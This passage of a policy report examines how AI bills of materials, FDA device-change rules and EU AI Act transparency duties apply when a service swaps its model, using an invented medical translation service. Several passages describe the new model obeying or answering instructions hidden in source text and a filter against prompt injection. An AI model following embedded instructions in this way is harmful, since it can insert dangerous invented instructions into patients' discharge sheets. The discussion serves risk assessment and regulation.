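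Two other elements describe what happens to users' text. "System data flow" records how data moves between the parts of the system, including any outside services it calls. "System data usage" can link to documents that explain what the system logs and whether anyone uses the data to improve the model.

Friedman and Leiserson, who want AI bills of materials to become standard, doubt that this list can serve as a minimum. Its authors call the elements "not mandatory", and some, such as "security controls", are so open-ended that two companies could fill them in quite differently. Friedman and Leiserson propose a shorter starting list that lists a model's origin separately from its supplier, the company or service the provider got it from. Both matter to a clinic, because the origin may determine whether the clinic's rules allow the model, and the supplier may be the company that receives the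 patients' text.

### The translation service's entry

The table shows what the invented service might record before and after its switch, using some of the general and G7 fields. All the details are invented.

| Field | Before the switch | After the switch |
|---|---|---|
| Service version | 7.4 | 8.0 |
| Date of SBOM | 3 February | 2 March |
| Model name | Model T | Model G |
| Model version | 4.2 | Unknown; the supplier updates the model under the same name |
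| Model producer | The provider | The model supplier |
| Model identifier | The provider's internal number | The name used in requests to the supplier |
| Model hash | A value calculated from the model file | Unknown; the provider has no copy of the file |
| Model licence | The provider's own | The supplier's commercial terms |
| Lineage | Trained from scratch by the provider | Unknown |
| Training data | Published translations under licence | Unknown |
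| Input processing | Splits the text into sentences | Adds an instruction to translate; wording withheld |
| Data flow | User to provider and back | User to provider to model supplier and back |
| Data usage | The provider deletes text after translating it | The supplier keeps text for 30 days |
| Known limitations | Mistranslates rare terms | May add content or answer the text |
| Security controls | Encryption, access controls | The same, plus a filter for text that resembles an instruction |

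A hash is a short string of characters that a program calculates from a file. Even a small change to the file gives a different hash, so two people can check that they have the same file without comparing all of it. CISA tells SBOM authors who have no access to the file to mark the hash as unknown. A provider that rents its model will usually lack that access.

A clinic's security team could learn from the second column of entries that a new company now receives the clinic's text and keeps it for a month. The team could then check whether the clinic's contracts and privacy rules allow that. The filter for instructions suggests that the provider considers prompt injection a risk, and the team could test the filter with a harmless example. If the switch took effect on the date of the new SBOM, the clinic could also identify the discharge sheets it had translated since then. Suitable software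 could compare the two lists automatically and alert the clinic when the model's name changed.

The team could not learn how often the new model makes mistakes. The performance elements in the G7 list cover security and operations, with examples such as uptime and response time. The provider could include the results of its own test on 1,000 sentences under known limitations, or link to a report, but the list has no field for them. The clinic also wouldn't know how the switch had affected the product's performance in the languages its patients speak.

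An entry of "unknown" means that the provider doesn't know the model's lineage, but the supplier surely does. Friedman and Leiserson point out that many of the largest suppliers treat lineage and training data as trade secrets, so these fields will often be empty for the models that people use most. They would still keep the fields and record the gaps, hoping that this puts pressure on suppliers. That seems right, but "unknown; supplier declined to disclose" would be more useful to the clinic than "unknown" alone.

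The team also couldn't check most of the entry. It never had the old model's file, so it could use even the old hash only to see whether the provider reported a change from one SBOM to the next. The bilingual nurse who reviews translations is unlikely to read a security document, so the provider would still need to write a separate notice for users.

### How accurate SBOMs are

*A Large Scale Empirical Analysis on the Adherence Gap* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) cites a Linux Foundation survey in which 90% of 341 organisations were implementing SBOMs or planning to. The figure combines the two groups, so it may reflect plans more than use.

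Their own study raises doubts about the quality of SBOMs. The researchers ran six SBOM tools on 3,287 public software projects in October 2024, then ran newer versions of the tools a year later, producing 55,444 SBOMs in total. Different tools agreed on only 7.84% to 12.77% of the packages on average, depending on the programming language. Accuracy for licences was below 20%. Newer versions of the tools also often disagreed with older ones. A clinic that compares two SBOMs may therefore find differences caused by an updated tool rather than a change in the product. The 2026 elements help a little because they include the tool's name and version.

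Some of the disagreement is less serious than it sounds. *Mind the Gap* (Prado, Boinot et al., 2026) compared the output of three tools with the exact component lists of 2,050 JavaScript and 1,276 Rust projects. In JavaScript, cdxgen found 98.72% of the components, Syft 43.78% and Trivy 32.71%. Syft and Trivy scored low mainly because they left out components that programmers use to build and test a product but that don't run in it. In one project, Syft listed all 2,249 of the components that do run and none of the 4,930 others. The standards don't settle which kinds belong in an SBOM, and a clinic would probably care most about the components that run in the product.

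The missing supplier names are a bigger problem for anyone who wants to trace a switch. None of the three tools filled in the supplier field for any component. *Beyond Compliance* (Bhuiyan, Besbes and colleagues, 2026) found the same gap in 10,000 SBOMs generated by GitHub, the largest site for sharing program code, and because of it none met the 2021 minimum. Versions were often missing too. Only 29.9% of the SBOMs for Python, which much AI software is written in, gave a version for every top-level component, compared with 98.8% for Swift, which is used mostly for iPhone apps. If a component had no version, GitHub's tool also left out everything inside it.

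Earlier studies had similar results. *Software Bill of Materials in Software Supply Chain Security* (2025), a literature review, describes one evaluation in which no tool produced complete and accurate lists across different kinds of software, and another in which attackers could have manipulated an SBOM's contents by confusing the tool. CISA is more confident, saying in the 2026 guidance that data quality has improved enough since 2021 for recipients to expect accurate SBOMs. The studies suggest that this is too optimistic, but they tested automatic tools on public code, and a company that prepares an SBOM for a paying customer can correct it by hand.

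It would need to do so after a switch like the translation service's. The tools mostly find components by reading the files in which programmers list the packages a project uses. A rented model doesn't appear in these files, because the provider's software reaches it over the internet. An automatically generated SBOM might well list the small package that sends requests to the model supplier but leave out the model. An observant customer could guess from that package's name that the switch had happened, but the provider would have to add the model to the SBOM deliberately.

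Records for AI models are incomplete in other ways. Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, generated AI bills of materials for 97,940 models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. The average completeness score was 54.31 out of 100. Fields the format requires, such as the format's version number, were always present, but documentation such as limitations and evaluation scored only 19.51% on average. About 73% of the entries gave a licence and 39% named at least one dataset.

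The score measures whether a field is filled in, not whether its content is true. It also covers only models with public pages, and a company that sells access to a model may document it better or worse. The provider depends on the supplier's documentation, and if the supplier has published nothing about the model's weaknesses, the provider can fill in that field only from its own tests.

### What even an accurate list can miss

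SBOMs suit software that comes in distinct releases, which a customer installs and keeps for a while, but an online service may change several times a day. CISA acknowledges that a new SBOM for each change could overwhelm both the sender and the recipient. One solution it mentions is to let the customer's software request the current SBOM through an automatic interface.

A snapshot solves the delivery problem, but it can contain only what the provider knows. If the model supplier replaces Model G with a newer version under the same name, the provider's own software doesn't change, so nothing prompts a new SBOM. A provider that rents a dated version avoids this problem and can put the date in the version field.

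ChatGPT routes messages to different models, so even if an SBOM listed them all, a subscriber would not know which one had answered a particular message. A change in settings might not appear in an SBOM at all. CISA lets authors leave out files that contain no code, so the component lists before and after Anthropic's edit to Claude Code's system prompt could have been identical. Friedman and Leiserson acknowledge that a bill of materials cannot fully capture how an AI system behaves at a given moment.

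The guidance is also voluntary, so providers can ignore it. Friedman and Leiserson worry that making AI bills of materials mandatory before companies have agreed on their contents would cause confusion. They suggest that governments and business customers could start by requiring companies to know what is in their products and to answer questions about it. The payment card industry already has a rule like this, which requires an inventory of software components without prescribing its form. Under such a rule, a clinic could ask whether an outside model processes its text, even if it never saw an SBOM. The clinic would have to trust the answer, as Friedman and Leiserson admit, because the records would stay inside the company.

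Morgan Lewis suggests that organisations with higher-risk uses check whether their contracts require prompt updates to AI SBOMs when a model changes. The translation service's 300 business customers might obtain such a term if they are large enough to negotiate. Its 2 million other users cannot negotiate and would be unlikely to know how to use an AI SBOM.

### Security advisories and their equivalent for behaviour

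SBOMs for ordinary software have a similar gap. They can show that a product contains a flawed component, but not whether the flaw harms that product. For example, a product might include a package with a flaw in the part that opens images, but never use the package to open one.

Software makers fill this gap with security advisories. In one format, the Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange (VEX), a statement names a product and a known vulnerability and gives the product one of four statuses: not affected, affected, fixed or under investigation. In the example with images, the maker would choose "not affected" and give the reason, and its customers could skip an urgent update. CISA expects advisories to warn customers of real risks and spare them work on risks that don't apply. An advisory can also change when the SBOM doesn't, because people may discover a flaw years after the component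 was added.

Prompt injection fits this format fairly well. If someone found that hidden text could alter the service's translations, the provider could issue a statement marked "affected" and advise clinics to check documents from strangers. "Fixed" would be harder to justify, because the known defences reduce the weakness but don't remove it. The status might have to remain "affected" as long as the service used an LLM, and customers tend to stop reading a warning that never changes.

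An invented instruction in a discharge sheet fits much less well. Most security teams would call it a quality error rather than a vulnerability, because there is no attacker and the model is working as its supplier built it. The provider could still use the format of an advisory to name the affected use, describe the known effect and recommend an action, such as counting the instructions in the original and the translation. The G7 list includes a link to known vulnerabilities but has no element for advisories of this kind. The provider would also have to decide which changes in behaviour deserve an advisory, whereas the rule of issuing a new SBOM for every update requires no such decision.

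## Judging whether the change is significant: lessons from medical device rules

Makers of medical devices have long had to judge which changes to their products are big enough to report. In the United States they report to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and a company that wrongly treats a change as minor may be selling its device illegally. FDA has explained in detail how to make this judgement, and a provider that switches backends can borrow much of the method even if its product isn't medical.

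Many devices reach the US market through a premarket notification, usually called a 510(k). The maker shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, and FDA clears it for sale. Riskier devices need premarket approval, which requires stronger evidence. A device with no equivalent on the market can use another route, called De Novo.

Under 21 CFR 807.81(a)(3), the maker of a cleared device needs a new 510(k) if a change "could significantly affect the safety or effectiveness of the device" or is a major change in its intended use. The maker can't sell the changed version until FDA clears it. The test for devices with premarket approval leaves out the word "significantly", so smaller changes can require an application.

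FDA admits that it and device makers sometimes interpret words like "significant" and "major" differently. It first published advice on these terms in 1997, and *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Software Change* (2017) gives its advice for software. Unlike the regulation that uses these terms, the advice isn't legally binding.

### FDA's questions about a software change

The maker first considers why it is making the change. If it intends to improve the device significantly, for instance to get better results for patients or to reduce a known risk, it probably needs a new 510(k) regardless of other factors. Significant improvements need permission because a change that can make a device much better can usually also make it worse, and so far only the maker has judged which it will do.

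Changes with a modest purpose can also have side effects, which the maker has to look for. FDA's example is an operating system upgrade that unexpectedly affects the software controlling the device's hardware. The maker then works through four questions:

1. Is the change meant only to strengthen cybersecurity, with no other effect on the device? If so, the maker probably just has to document the change and its reasoning.
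2. Does the change only bring the device back to the specification that FDA cleared? One example is a fix for software that cut off a sample's ID number at an invalid character. This, too, probably needs only documentation.
3. Does the change create or alter a risk of serious harm that the cleared device doesn't already control, or does it require a new or altered safeguard against such harm? Serious harm means an injury that needs professional medical care, permanent impairment or death. If the answer is yes, the maker probably needs a new 510(k).
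4. Could the change significantly affect clinical functions or performance that are directly tied to the device's intended use? Again, a yes probably means a new 510(k).

FDA's worked examples help show which changes need a new 510(k). A laboratory analyser that runs 20% faster because the maker shortened a chemical reaction needs one, since the test results could change, but an analyser that runs 5% faster because it moves samples more quickly does not. A change's effect matters more than the amount of code rewritten. Putting a new company logo on every screen may involve changes to many parts of the software, but it is unlikely to need FDA's permission.

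The guidance's closest match to a backend switch is a change to a "core algorithm", meaning an algorithm that directly contributes to what the device is for. FDA warns that completely rewriting such an algorithm may require a new 510(k) even if the maker's performance claims and the known risks stay the same, because the rewrite may affect performance indirectly. Replacing a translation model is a bigger change than rewriting it.

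In another example, a patient monitor contains a blood-oxygen sensor made by another company, which releases a new version of the sensor. The monitor's maker has to adjust the monitor's software to recognise the new version number, but it doesn't need a new 510(k), because the sensor's specifications for collecting and processing data haven't changed. A company that rents an LLM would struggle to use this argument, because model suppliers rarely promise that a new version will behave like the last one. The company would have to test the new version to find out.

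Makers must also compare each new version with the one FDA last cleared, not with the version just before it. Otherwise a company could turn a device into something quite different through a series of updates, none of them significant alone. When several changes come at once, the maker assesses them separately and together. If Claude Code had been a medical device, Anthropic would have had to consider the combined effect of its three changes in the spring of 2026 as well as each one.

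### The translation service as a medical device

The invented translation service probably isn't a medical device, because US law defines a device largely by what its maker intends it for, such as diagnosing or treating disease, and the provider offers general translation. But suppose the provider also sells clinics a version for discharge instructions, which FDA cleared with the old model. To catch wrong doses, the software checks that the original and the translation contain the same numbers. The provider now wants to replace the old model with the rented LLM that it tested on 1,000 sentences. The clinic version, its number check and the test are all fictional.

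| FDA's question | Answer for the translation device | New 510(k)? |
|---|---|---|
| Is the change meant as a significant improvement? | Yes, if the aim is fewer mistranslations; no, if it is only to save money | Probably, if yes |
| Is it only for cybersecurity? | No | Continue |
| Does it only restore the cleared specification? | No | Continue |
| Does it create or alter an uncontrolled risk of serious harm? | Yes: the model can invent instructions or answer the text | Probably |
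| Does it require a new safeguard against serious harm? | Yes: a filter for text that resembles an instruction | Probably |
| Could it significantly affect performance tied to the intended use? | Yes: serious mistranslations fall by 60% | Probably |

The provider could have stopped at the first question it answered "yes". Going through all the questions shows that it would need a new 510(k) even if its only reason for the change were to save money.

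The provider might argue that the change creates no new risks, since patients could always receive a wrong instruction and now receive fewer of them. One of FDA's examples deals with this kind of argument. The maker of a brain monitor adds another measurement to the screen. Doctors could already misdiagnose a patient because of a wrong reading, but an error in calculating the added measurement is a new cause of misdiagnosis. The cleared monitor has no safeguard against that cause, so the maker needs a new 510(k).

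Invented text in a discharge sheet is likewise a new cause of an existing danger. The number check would catch an invented dose of 20 mg, but it would miss an added instruction to stop taking a blood thinner. Following that instruction could lead to a stroke, which is clearly serious harm.

FDA exempts safeguards that merely add to ones that already work. In one example, software prints patients' names on every page of a report that already carried ID numbers. The translation device's filter doesn't fit this exemption, even if the provider describes it as an extra precaution. The device never had a filter because the old model couldn't follow instructions, and the filter is necessary now because the new model can.

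### Why a better average doesn't settle the matter

In the invented test, total failures fell from 30 to 21, but this isn't enough to show that the new model is safer or that the provider can go ahead. FDA asks makers to identify every new risk and every change in an existing one, and at this stage it doesn't let them offset one risk against another. This makes sense because safeguards and working habits develop around the old errors. The number check and the nurse's review both work better against mistranslations than against fluent additions.

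FDA also tells makers to judge a risk by the severity of the harm alone if they can't estimate the overall probability of harm. Software failures tend to be systematic, meaning that the same conditions produce the same failure every time, so traditional statistics don't give their probability. This reasoning fits LLMs less neatly, since some of their failures are random and a provider can count them. But the count applies only to the sentences tested. A clinic whose discharge sheets contain many headings phrased as questions could see far more than four answers per 1,000 sentences.

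Even if the test had found no invented content, the true rate could still be as high as 3 or 4 in 1,000, and researchers have already documented invented content in other LLM translations. If a maker concludes that a change could significantly affect safety, it needs a new 510(k) even if all its tests go well. A maker that had decided against a new 510(k) must reconsider if a test gives an unexpected result.

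One objection is that FDA review delays a better product. If a clinic translates 1,000 sentences a day and FDA takes 100 days to clear the new model, the clinic's translations will contain 900 more failures than if it had switched immediately, and some of those could hurt someone. Whether the delay does more harm than good depends partly on how many of the new errors the clinic's staff would catch, which nobody knows before the switch. But the change test doesn't account for the harm caused by delay.

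The test determines only whether FDA reviews the evidence before patients are exposed. FDA may well clear the new model, but the provider can't count on it. A 510(k) requires that any new technology not raise different questions of safety and effectiveness from those of the older device. A translator that obeys hidden text may raise such questions, and the provider might then have to use the slower De Novo route.

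### Agreeing on changes in advance

AI developers retrain their models often, and a new application for every significant update would be slow for them and for FDA. In December 2022 Congress added section 515C to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which lets FDA authorise a predetermined change control plan (PCCP) together with a device. A manufacturer that chooses to have a plan can make the changes in it without a new application, even though they are significant enough to need one otherwise.

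FDA set out what a plan for an AI device should contain in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), and FDA's August 2025 reissue of the guidance keeps the same three parts:

- **Description of modifications.** The maker lists each planned change and the performance it expects. It also states whether the updates will be automatic and whether all customers will get the same one.
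- **Modification protocol.** The maker explains how it will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release the update. It sets the pass marks in advance. If a new version fails and the maker can't trace the failure to something outside the plan, it records the failure and doesn't release the version.
- **Impact assessment.** The maker weighs the benefits and risks of each change, alone and in combination with the others, and explains how it will control the risks.

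The 2024 text includes invented examples of changes that fit a plan and changes that don't. In one, hospital software sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. Its plan allows retraining to reduce false alarms, as long as the software still detects nearly as many real emergencies as the original version. After retraining, the maker notices that the model can also predict instability before it begins. Advertising this would require a new application, because the plan has no method for testing predictions.

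In another example, software analyses photographs of skin lesions for doctors. The maker may add new smartphones if their cameras meet a specification in the plan. It must go back to FDA before adding heat-sensing cameras or offering the software directly to patients.

A change can also fall outside a plan because of how the maker carried it out. Suppose the maker of software that recommends ventilator settings retrains its model for a group of patients named in the plan, but has to determine the correct answers by a different standard from the one it promised. The maker then needs a new application, even though the change is mentioned in the plan.

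Fibresolve, which helps doctors diagnose a lung disease called idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, has such a plan. According to *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis*, Fibresolve's updated model had to meet the accuracy targets set for the original. The developers also compared the new model with the previous one in separate groups of patients, to confirm that it was no worse for any group. A translation company could do the same for each language, so that improvements in Spanish don't hide a decline in Haitian Creole.

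### Whether a backend switch could fit a plan

At a webinar in January 2025, a participant asked FDA a similar question, whether a device with non-AI algorithms could have a plan for improving them with AI (transcript, *Final Guidance*, 2025). MiRa Jacobs of FDA replied that it would depend on the device, but that it was reasonable to consult the guidance. Nicholas Petrick, also of FDA, added that the approach would be "a little bit problematic", because the AI version might need very different studies from the original software.

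The two cases differ because the old translation model was already a kind of AI, but Petrick's concern applies to both. A study designed to count mistranslations may not show how often a model invents text or follows instructions in the source text instead of translating them.

There is some reason to allow such a plan, because FDA accepts changes to a model's internal structure if the maker justifies them, and a provider could name the exact LLM it intends to use and test it thoroughly. But most of the changes that FDA lists as suitable are narrower, such as retraining on new data of the same type, supporting more equipment, and improving results for a particular group of patients.

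FDA also expects the maker to say what data it used for training, and it wants the test data kept away from the people developing the model. A company that rents a model may know nothing about its training data, and it has to send its test sentences to the supplier whenever it runs a test. A plan written for the old model would therefore probably not cover a first switch to an LLM.

An authorised change plan might cover the next update to the LLM. Suppose FDA has cleared the translation device with one dated version of the LLM and has authorised a plan for moving to later versions. The provider may install a later version if, on 1,000 fresh sentences, it produces at most 12 serious mistranslations, 5 inventions and 4 answers in place of translations. The next version produces 8, 7 and 4. Its total of 19 errors is below the combined limit of 21, but it exceeds the limit on inventions, so the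 provider can't install it under the plan.

That may be unfair to the new version. If its true rate were still 5 inventions per 1,000 sentences, it would exceed the limit by chance nearly four times in ten. The provider would need a larger test and a stated margin for chance differences, like the one in FDA's alarm example. Bilingual reviewers are expensive, so the provider might want another LLM to count the failures. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) notes that FDA's guidance on these plans sets no validation thresholds for LLM judges. It proposes that makers document an independent clinical evaluation of any update such a judge has selected.

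Under FDA's rules, a maker that departs from its plan for changing a device will generally be selling that device illegally. The model's provider would therefore have to keep selling access to date-stamped versions of the model, so that no update could reach patients untested.

FDA has not yet settled how to treat LLMs in devices. At the 2025 webinar, Amir Khan of FDA said the guidance covers generative AI, which includes LLMs, but has no specific recommendations for it. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (April 2026) reported that FDA had authorised no generative AI devices.

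In August 2026, FDA published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI. FDA notes that these devices accept open-ended inputs, produce variable outputs and can change through their models and prompts, according to a summary by the law firm Arnold & Porter, *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). Makers may also need to monitor the underlying general-purpose model as well as their own version of it, according to another law firm's summary, Katten's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI* (2026). FDA also suggests that makers could repeat benchmark tests after modifying a device.

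One idea in the paper might let FDA see details about a model that the supplier won't share with its customers. The supplier could give FDA a master file about the model, and device makers could then refer to the file in their applications. According to Applied Clinical Trials (2026), submitting a file would not authorise the model for use in any device, and each device maker would still have to show that its own product was safe and effective.

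None of this is policy yet. Lenz (2026) stresses in *Regulating a Moving Target* that the paper is neither draft nor final guidance. RAPS's *GenAI* reports more than 500 comments with competing advice.

### What device users learn about updates

FDA gives more guidance on what to tell users than the rules on software bills of materials do. It recommends that the labelling of a device with an authorised predetermined change control plan (PCCP), including its instructions for use, state that the device uses machine learning and has such a plan. Users should know that updates may change how the device performs, what inputs it takes or how they should use it.

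After a change, FDA recommends that the labelling describe it, summarise the device's current performance and the data behind the change, and explain how users will hear about updates. The labelling shouldn't mention planned changes that haven't been made yet, since users might think they already have them. Most of this is advice, but section 515C lets FDA require any labelling needed for safe use of the device as it changes. FDA can also require the maker to notify people if the device doesn't work as intended under the plan.

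A clinic could use the performance summary to learn how often the new translation model makes each kind of error, which it couldn't learn from a software bill of materials (SBOM).

FDA also suggests questions for makers to consider when writing a plan. Will users see which version produced a particular result? Can they read the new labelling before an update, or refuse the update? If the maker can run old patient data through the new model, will it tell patients and users when the results differ in a way that matters? Doing this would be demanding for the translation service, which would have to translate old discharge sheets again and contact clinics about any dangerous differences.

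The public can learn about a plan from the summary that FDA publishes when it authorises a device. FDA recommends that the summary cover the planned changes, the tests, the pass marks and how users will hear about updates. Makers may leave out trade secrets.

*Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* reports that 28 of the 168 AI devices that FDA cleared or approved in 2024, or about 17%, had predetermined change control plans. Fifteen of the 28 were in radiology. The share may have grown since, because FDA issued its final guidance on these plans in December 2024. But most AI devices now in use probably predate that guidance, since FDA had authorised over 1,247 by mid-2025, according to *Scaling medical device regulatory science using large language models*.

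It is less clear how much the summaries reveal about the plans. They often leave out other useful information. Only 77 of the 168 gave the sex, race or ethnicity of the people in the maker's data, so a clinic reading one of the others may be unable to tell whether the maker tested the device on patients like its own.

Updates are also difficult to trace from public records. *Regulating AI Adaptation* (2024) reported that little was known about how often AI devices were updated. Company and product names often vary between FDA records, so the researchers had to work out which records belonged to the same device.

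### The European rule

In the European Union, makers of all but the lowest-risk devices generally deal with a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state designates to assess devices. Under the Medical Device Regulation as adopted in 2017, makers must get the notified body's approval for changes to the highest-risk devices if the changes could affect safety, performance or the conditions of use. For other devices that the body oversees, makers must tell it about planned substantial changes to the quality management system or the range of devices covered.

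The basic idea is close to the American one and is similarly hard to apply. *Responsibility and Regulation* (2024) notes that professionals don't fully agree on what counts as a substantial change to software.

*Regulating radiology AI medical devices that evolve in their lifecycle* (2024) identifies an EU counterpart to the PCCP in the AI Act, which covers high-risk AI systems that continue to learn after sale. If the maker planned a change and documented it for the first assessment, the change doesn't count as a substantial modification. As in the United States, a maker would have to foresee the switch to an LLM to benefit from this rule.

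### Changes and products that escape review

FDA's change test determines whether a maker must notify the regulator before releasing a change, not whether it must tell users. A maker that concludes it doesn't need a new 510(k) keeps its written reasons on file. FDA's investigators can ask to see the file, but customers have no right to see it. If the maker wrongly answered no to the question about new risks, the mistake might therefore go unnoticed until an inspection or an accident.

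Even good labelling may not reach everyone affected. The translation device's labelling goes to the clinic's staff, so patients would learn of the new model only if someone there told them.

Many AI tools in clinics aren't medical devices. Section 520(o) of the same Act excludes several kinds of software, including some that supports doctors' decisions, if the doctors can review the basis for its recommendations themselves. General-purpose writing and translation tools usually fall outside the definition too. So a clinic can use both a heart monitor whose maker needs FDA's permission to change the alarm algorithm and a translation website whose provider can replace the whole model without telling FDA.

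## What AI transparency law requires after a switch

Most AI transparency laws require companies to tell people when they are dealing with a machine or reading machine-written text, but few require companies to say which system they use or to announce that they have replaced it. A provider that replaces a translation model with an LLM can therefore often comply without telling users anything new. There are exceptions, some of which affect clinics more than the provider.

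Europe's main law on AI transparency is the AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024. The transparency duties in its Article 50 have applied since 2 August 2026. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) gives the Commission's interpretation of them. When the European Commission (2026) approved the draft in July, it said the guidelines would apply only after formal adoption, once the translations were ready. The European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), a web page last updated on 5 November, describes them as adopted and offers the translations.

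The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. But the national authorities that enforce Article 50 will probably use the guidelines as a starting point. A company that violates the article risks a fine of up to 15 million euros or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two.

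The Act gives different duties to providers and deployers. A deployer is a person or organisation, such as a clinic, that uses an AI system professionally. The hypothetical translation company is a provider because it offers the service under its own name, even though it rents the model. Article 50 applies to AI systems and not to the models inside them, so the model supplier has no duty under it for this service. The translation company has a provider's duties wherever it is based if it offers the service in the EU.

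### Telling people that they are dealing with AI

Under Article 50(1), a provider must design any AI system intended to interact directly with people so that they learn they are interacting with AI no later than their first interaction. The European Commission thinks one prominent notice will usually be enough, but it expects reminders in riskier settings, such as health advice, AI companions and conversations with people in distress. The system must also disclose that it is AI when someone asks.

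A provider can't rely solely on its terms and conditions, a vague name such as "assistant", or a general statement that services on the website use AI. The sentence "this system uses LLMs" is also insufficient alone because, according to the Commission, it describes the technology without explaining what the system does for the user or that its replies are artificial.

That makes sense for a chatbot, since many people don't know what an LLM is. But a clinic that wanted to know about a backend switch would learn more from "this system uses LLMs" than from "you are interacting with an AI system", which may have been true for years. The Commission hasn't forbidden the LLM statement, and a provider can easily use both.

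Providers don't have to give notice if it would be obvious to a "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect" person that they are interacting with an AI. The Commission limits this exception to cases that leave almost no doubt, such as coding assistants available only to professional developers and computer-controlled characters in single-player games. Public awareness that chatbots exist isn't enough. If children, elderly people or people with disabilities are likely to use the system, the provider has to consider what would be obvious to them.

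### Whether a translation box is an interactive system

The European Commission lists automated translation and transcription tools among its examples of systems that don't interact directly with people. Yet a translation box seems to fit the Commission's general description of interaction, because the user enters text and the system responds with output that depends on it. The exchange can be as short as one prompt and one reply.

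It gives no separate reason for that example. One likely reason is that interaction must have a "genuine conversational or responsive character", and someone who pastes a letter into a translator is using a tool rather than talking to it. The notice would also do little good, because hardly anyone believes that a person is typing the translation.

The example fits the old model better than the new one, which sometimes answers the text instead of translating it. These answers probably don't bring the service under Article 50(1), which covers systems *intended* to interact with people. This argument would be weaker if the provider learnt that people were using the translation box as a chatbot and began to advertise it as one.

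A provider might also add a feature that lets users ask why the translator chose a word, or request a friendlier version. Such features are much easier to build with an LLM, so a switch that needs no notice today could lead to a product that needs one a few months later. If a user then typed "Are you a human?", the product should translate the question if the user wanted a translation, but must disclose that it is AI if the user was asking the product itself.

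### When a replacement calls for a new notice

Even if the translation box were an interactive system, Article 50 wouldn't require a new notice after the switch. Providers must keep people informed throughout the system's life, but only of the fact that it is AI. The old neural model was AI too, so the same notice would be true before and after.

The guidelines come closest to addressing a switch where the European Commission suggests periodic reminders in longer conversations with voice systems, particularly after an interruption or "a change of the role of the AI system". A telephone assistant changes its role if it stops booking appointments and starts giving health advice, even if the same model runs throughout, but not if a new model books the same appointments.

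Article 50(1) matters much more when the old component was a person or simple software. The table applies it to several switches.

| Before | After | New notice under Article 50(1)? |
|---|---|---|
| Employees answer a support chat | An LLM answers | Yes |
| Fixed rules select a standard reply | An LLM answers | Yes, unless it is obvious |
| Employees write replies | Employees review and send replies drafted by an LLM | No |
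| One LLM answers | Another LLM answers | No |
| A neural model translates | An LLM translates | No |
| A neural model translates | An LLM translates and discusses the translation | Yes, for the discussion, unless it is obvious |

The second row depends on the Act's definition of AI, which leaves out simple automatic responses such as traditional out-of-office emails. In the third row, the employees have to do a proper review. The Commission warns that a company can't avoid the duty merely because a person could have stepped in.

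ChatGPT's safety routing belongs in the fourth row. Under the guidelines, a chatbot whose users may be in distress will probably have to remind them that it is AI. It can do that without telling them that a different model is now replying, and ChatGPT's subscribers had complained about not being told.

### Marking what the model writes

Article 50(2) requires providers of systems that generate synthetic text, images, audio or video to mark the output so that software can recognise it as artificial. They must also make a means of detection available. One method for text is a watermark, a statistical pattern in word choice that readers don't notice but a program can find.

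The duty doesn't apply to a system that leaves the meaning of its input substantially unchanged, and the European Commission gives AI translations of text as an example. The invented service therefore doesn't need to mark its translations, whichever model produces them. Transcriptions of conversations are also exempt, but summaries and rewriting that changes a text's style, structure and meaning are not.

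The exemption is based on the assumption that the translation is faithful. On a strict reading, it wouldn't cover the nine outputs in 1,000 in which the new model invented content or answered the text instead of translating it. The provider can't mark only those outputs because it doesn't know which they are. It could mark every translation, but that would not help a nurse find the bad ones.

Regulators seem unlikely to pursue this, partly because the outputs are short. The Commission's guidance comes with a voluntary code of practice on marking, which about 190 organisations had signed by 31 July. According to the law firm Paul, Weiss (2026), the code exempts text under 200 tokens, or about 150 words, from watermarking.

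Marking becomes a practical problem if the provider adds a button that summarises a document before translating it. The provider may rely on a watermark applied by the model supplier, but it remains responsible for compliance. *Time Running Out as AI Transparency Guidelines Published* (2026), a summary by the Irish law firm William Fry, advises such companies to get warranties and evidence from their suppliers. They would need to do this again at every backend switch. If the first supplier watermarks its text and the second doesn't, the provider could break the law as soon as it switches, even if users see no change in the product.

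Providers whose generative systems were on the market before 2 August 2026 had until 2 December to start marking their output. This extension applied only to marking, so a chatbot on the market since 2025 still had to identify itself as AI from August.

A mark doesn't have to show which model produced the text. The Commission says the duty concerns the content's artificial origin, not who created it, and providers don't have to keep a full history of each item. A watermark may still reveal the supplier by accident, because if only one company's detector recognises the pattern, the text probably came from that company's model. This clue may become less useful after 2 February 2027, when, according to Paul, Weiss, providers must make their watermark detectors work together, possibly through a shared tool that doesn't depend on the provider.

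Article 50 also requires deployers to label deepfakes and some AI-generated text that they publish to inform the public about matters of public interest. A discharge sheet for one patient doesn't count as published. A clinic that put an AI-written vaccination leaflet on its website would have to label it unless someone had properly reviewed it and the clinic took editorial responsibility. That label, too, would show that AI was involved, but not which model the clinic had used.

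### What model suppliers must tell providers

The AI Act does require some information about the model itself, but mostly for companies that build on it. According to the amended text on the European Commission's page *Article 53*, providers of general-purpose AI models must keep technical documentation and make it available to authorities and to companies that intend to build the model into their own systems. The Commission's *General FAQ* explains that this is meant to let those companies understand what the model can and can't do and meet their own duties under the Act.

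Annex XII sets out the minimum information that a model's supplier must give to companies that build on the model. The list, reproduced in ai-act-law.eu's *Annex XII Transparency information referred to in Article 53(1), point (b)*, includes the tasks the model is intended for, the kinds of system it can go into, the supplier's acceptable use policies, the release date and how the model works with other software. It also includes the model's architecture, its licence, the maximum size of its inputs and, where applicable, the type and origin of its training data.

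This could fill some gaps in the translation service's software bill of materials, where the provider had entered "unknown" for the model's training data. A supplier covered by Article 53 should be able to tell the provider at least what types of data it used and where they came from. The provider shouldn't expect a list of every document, because suppliers can still protect trade secrets and confidential business information under the wording that Better Regulation reproduces.

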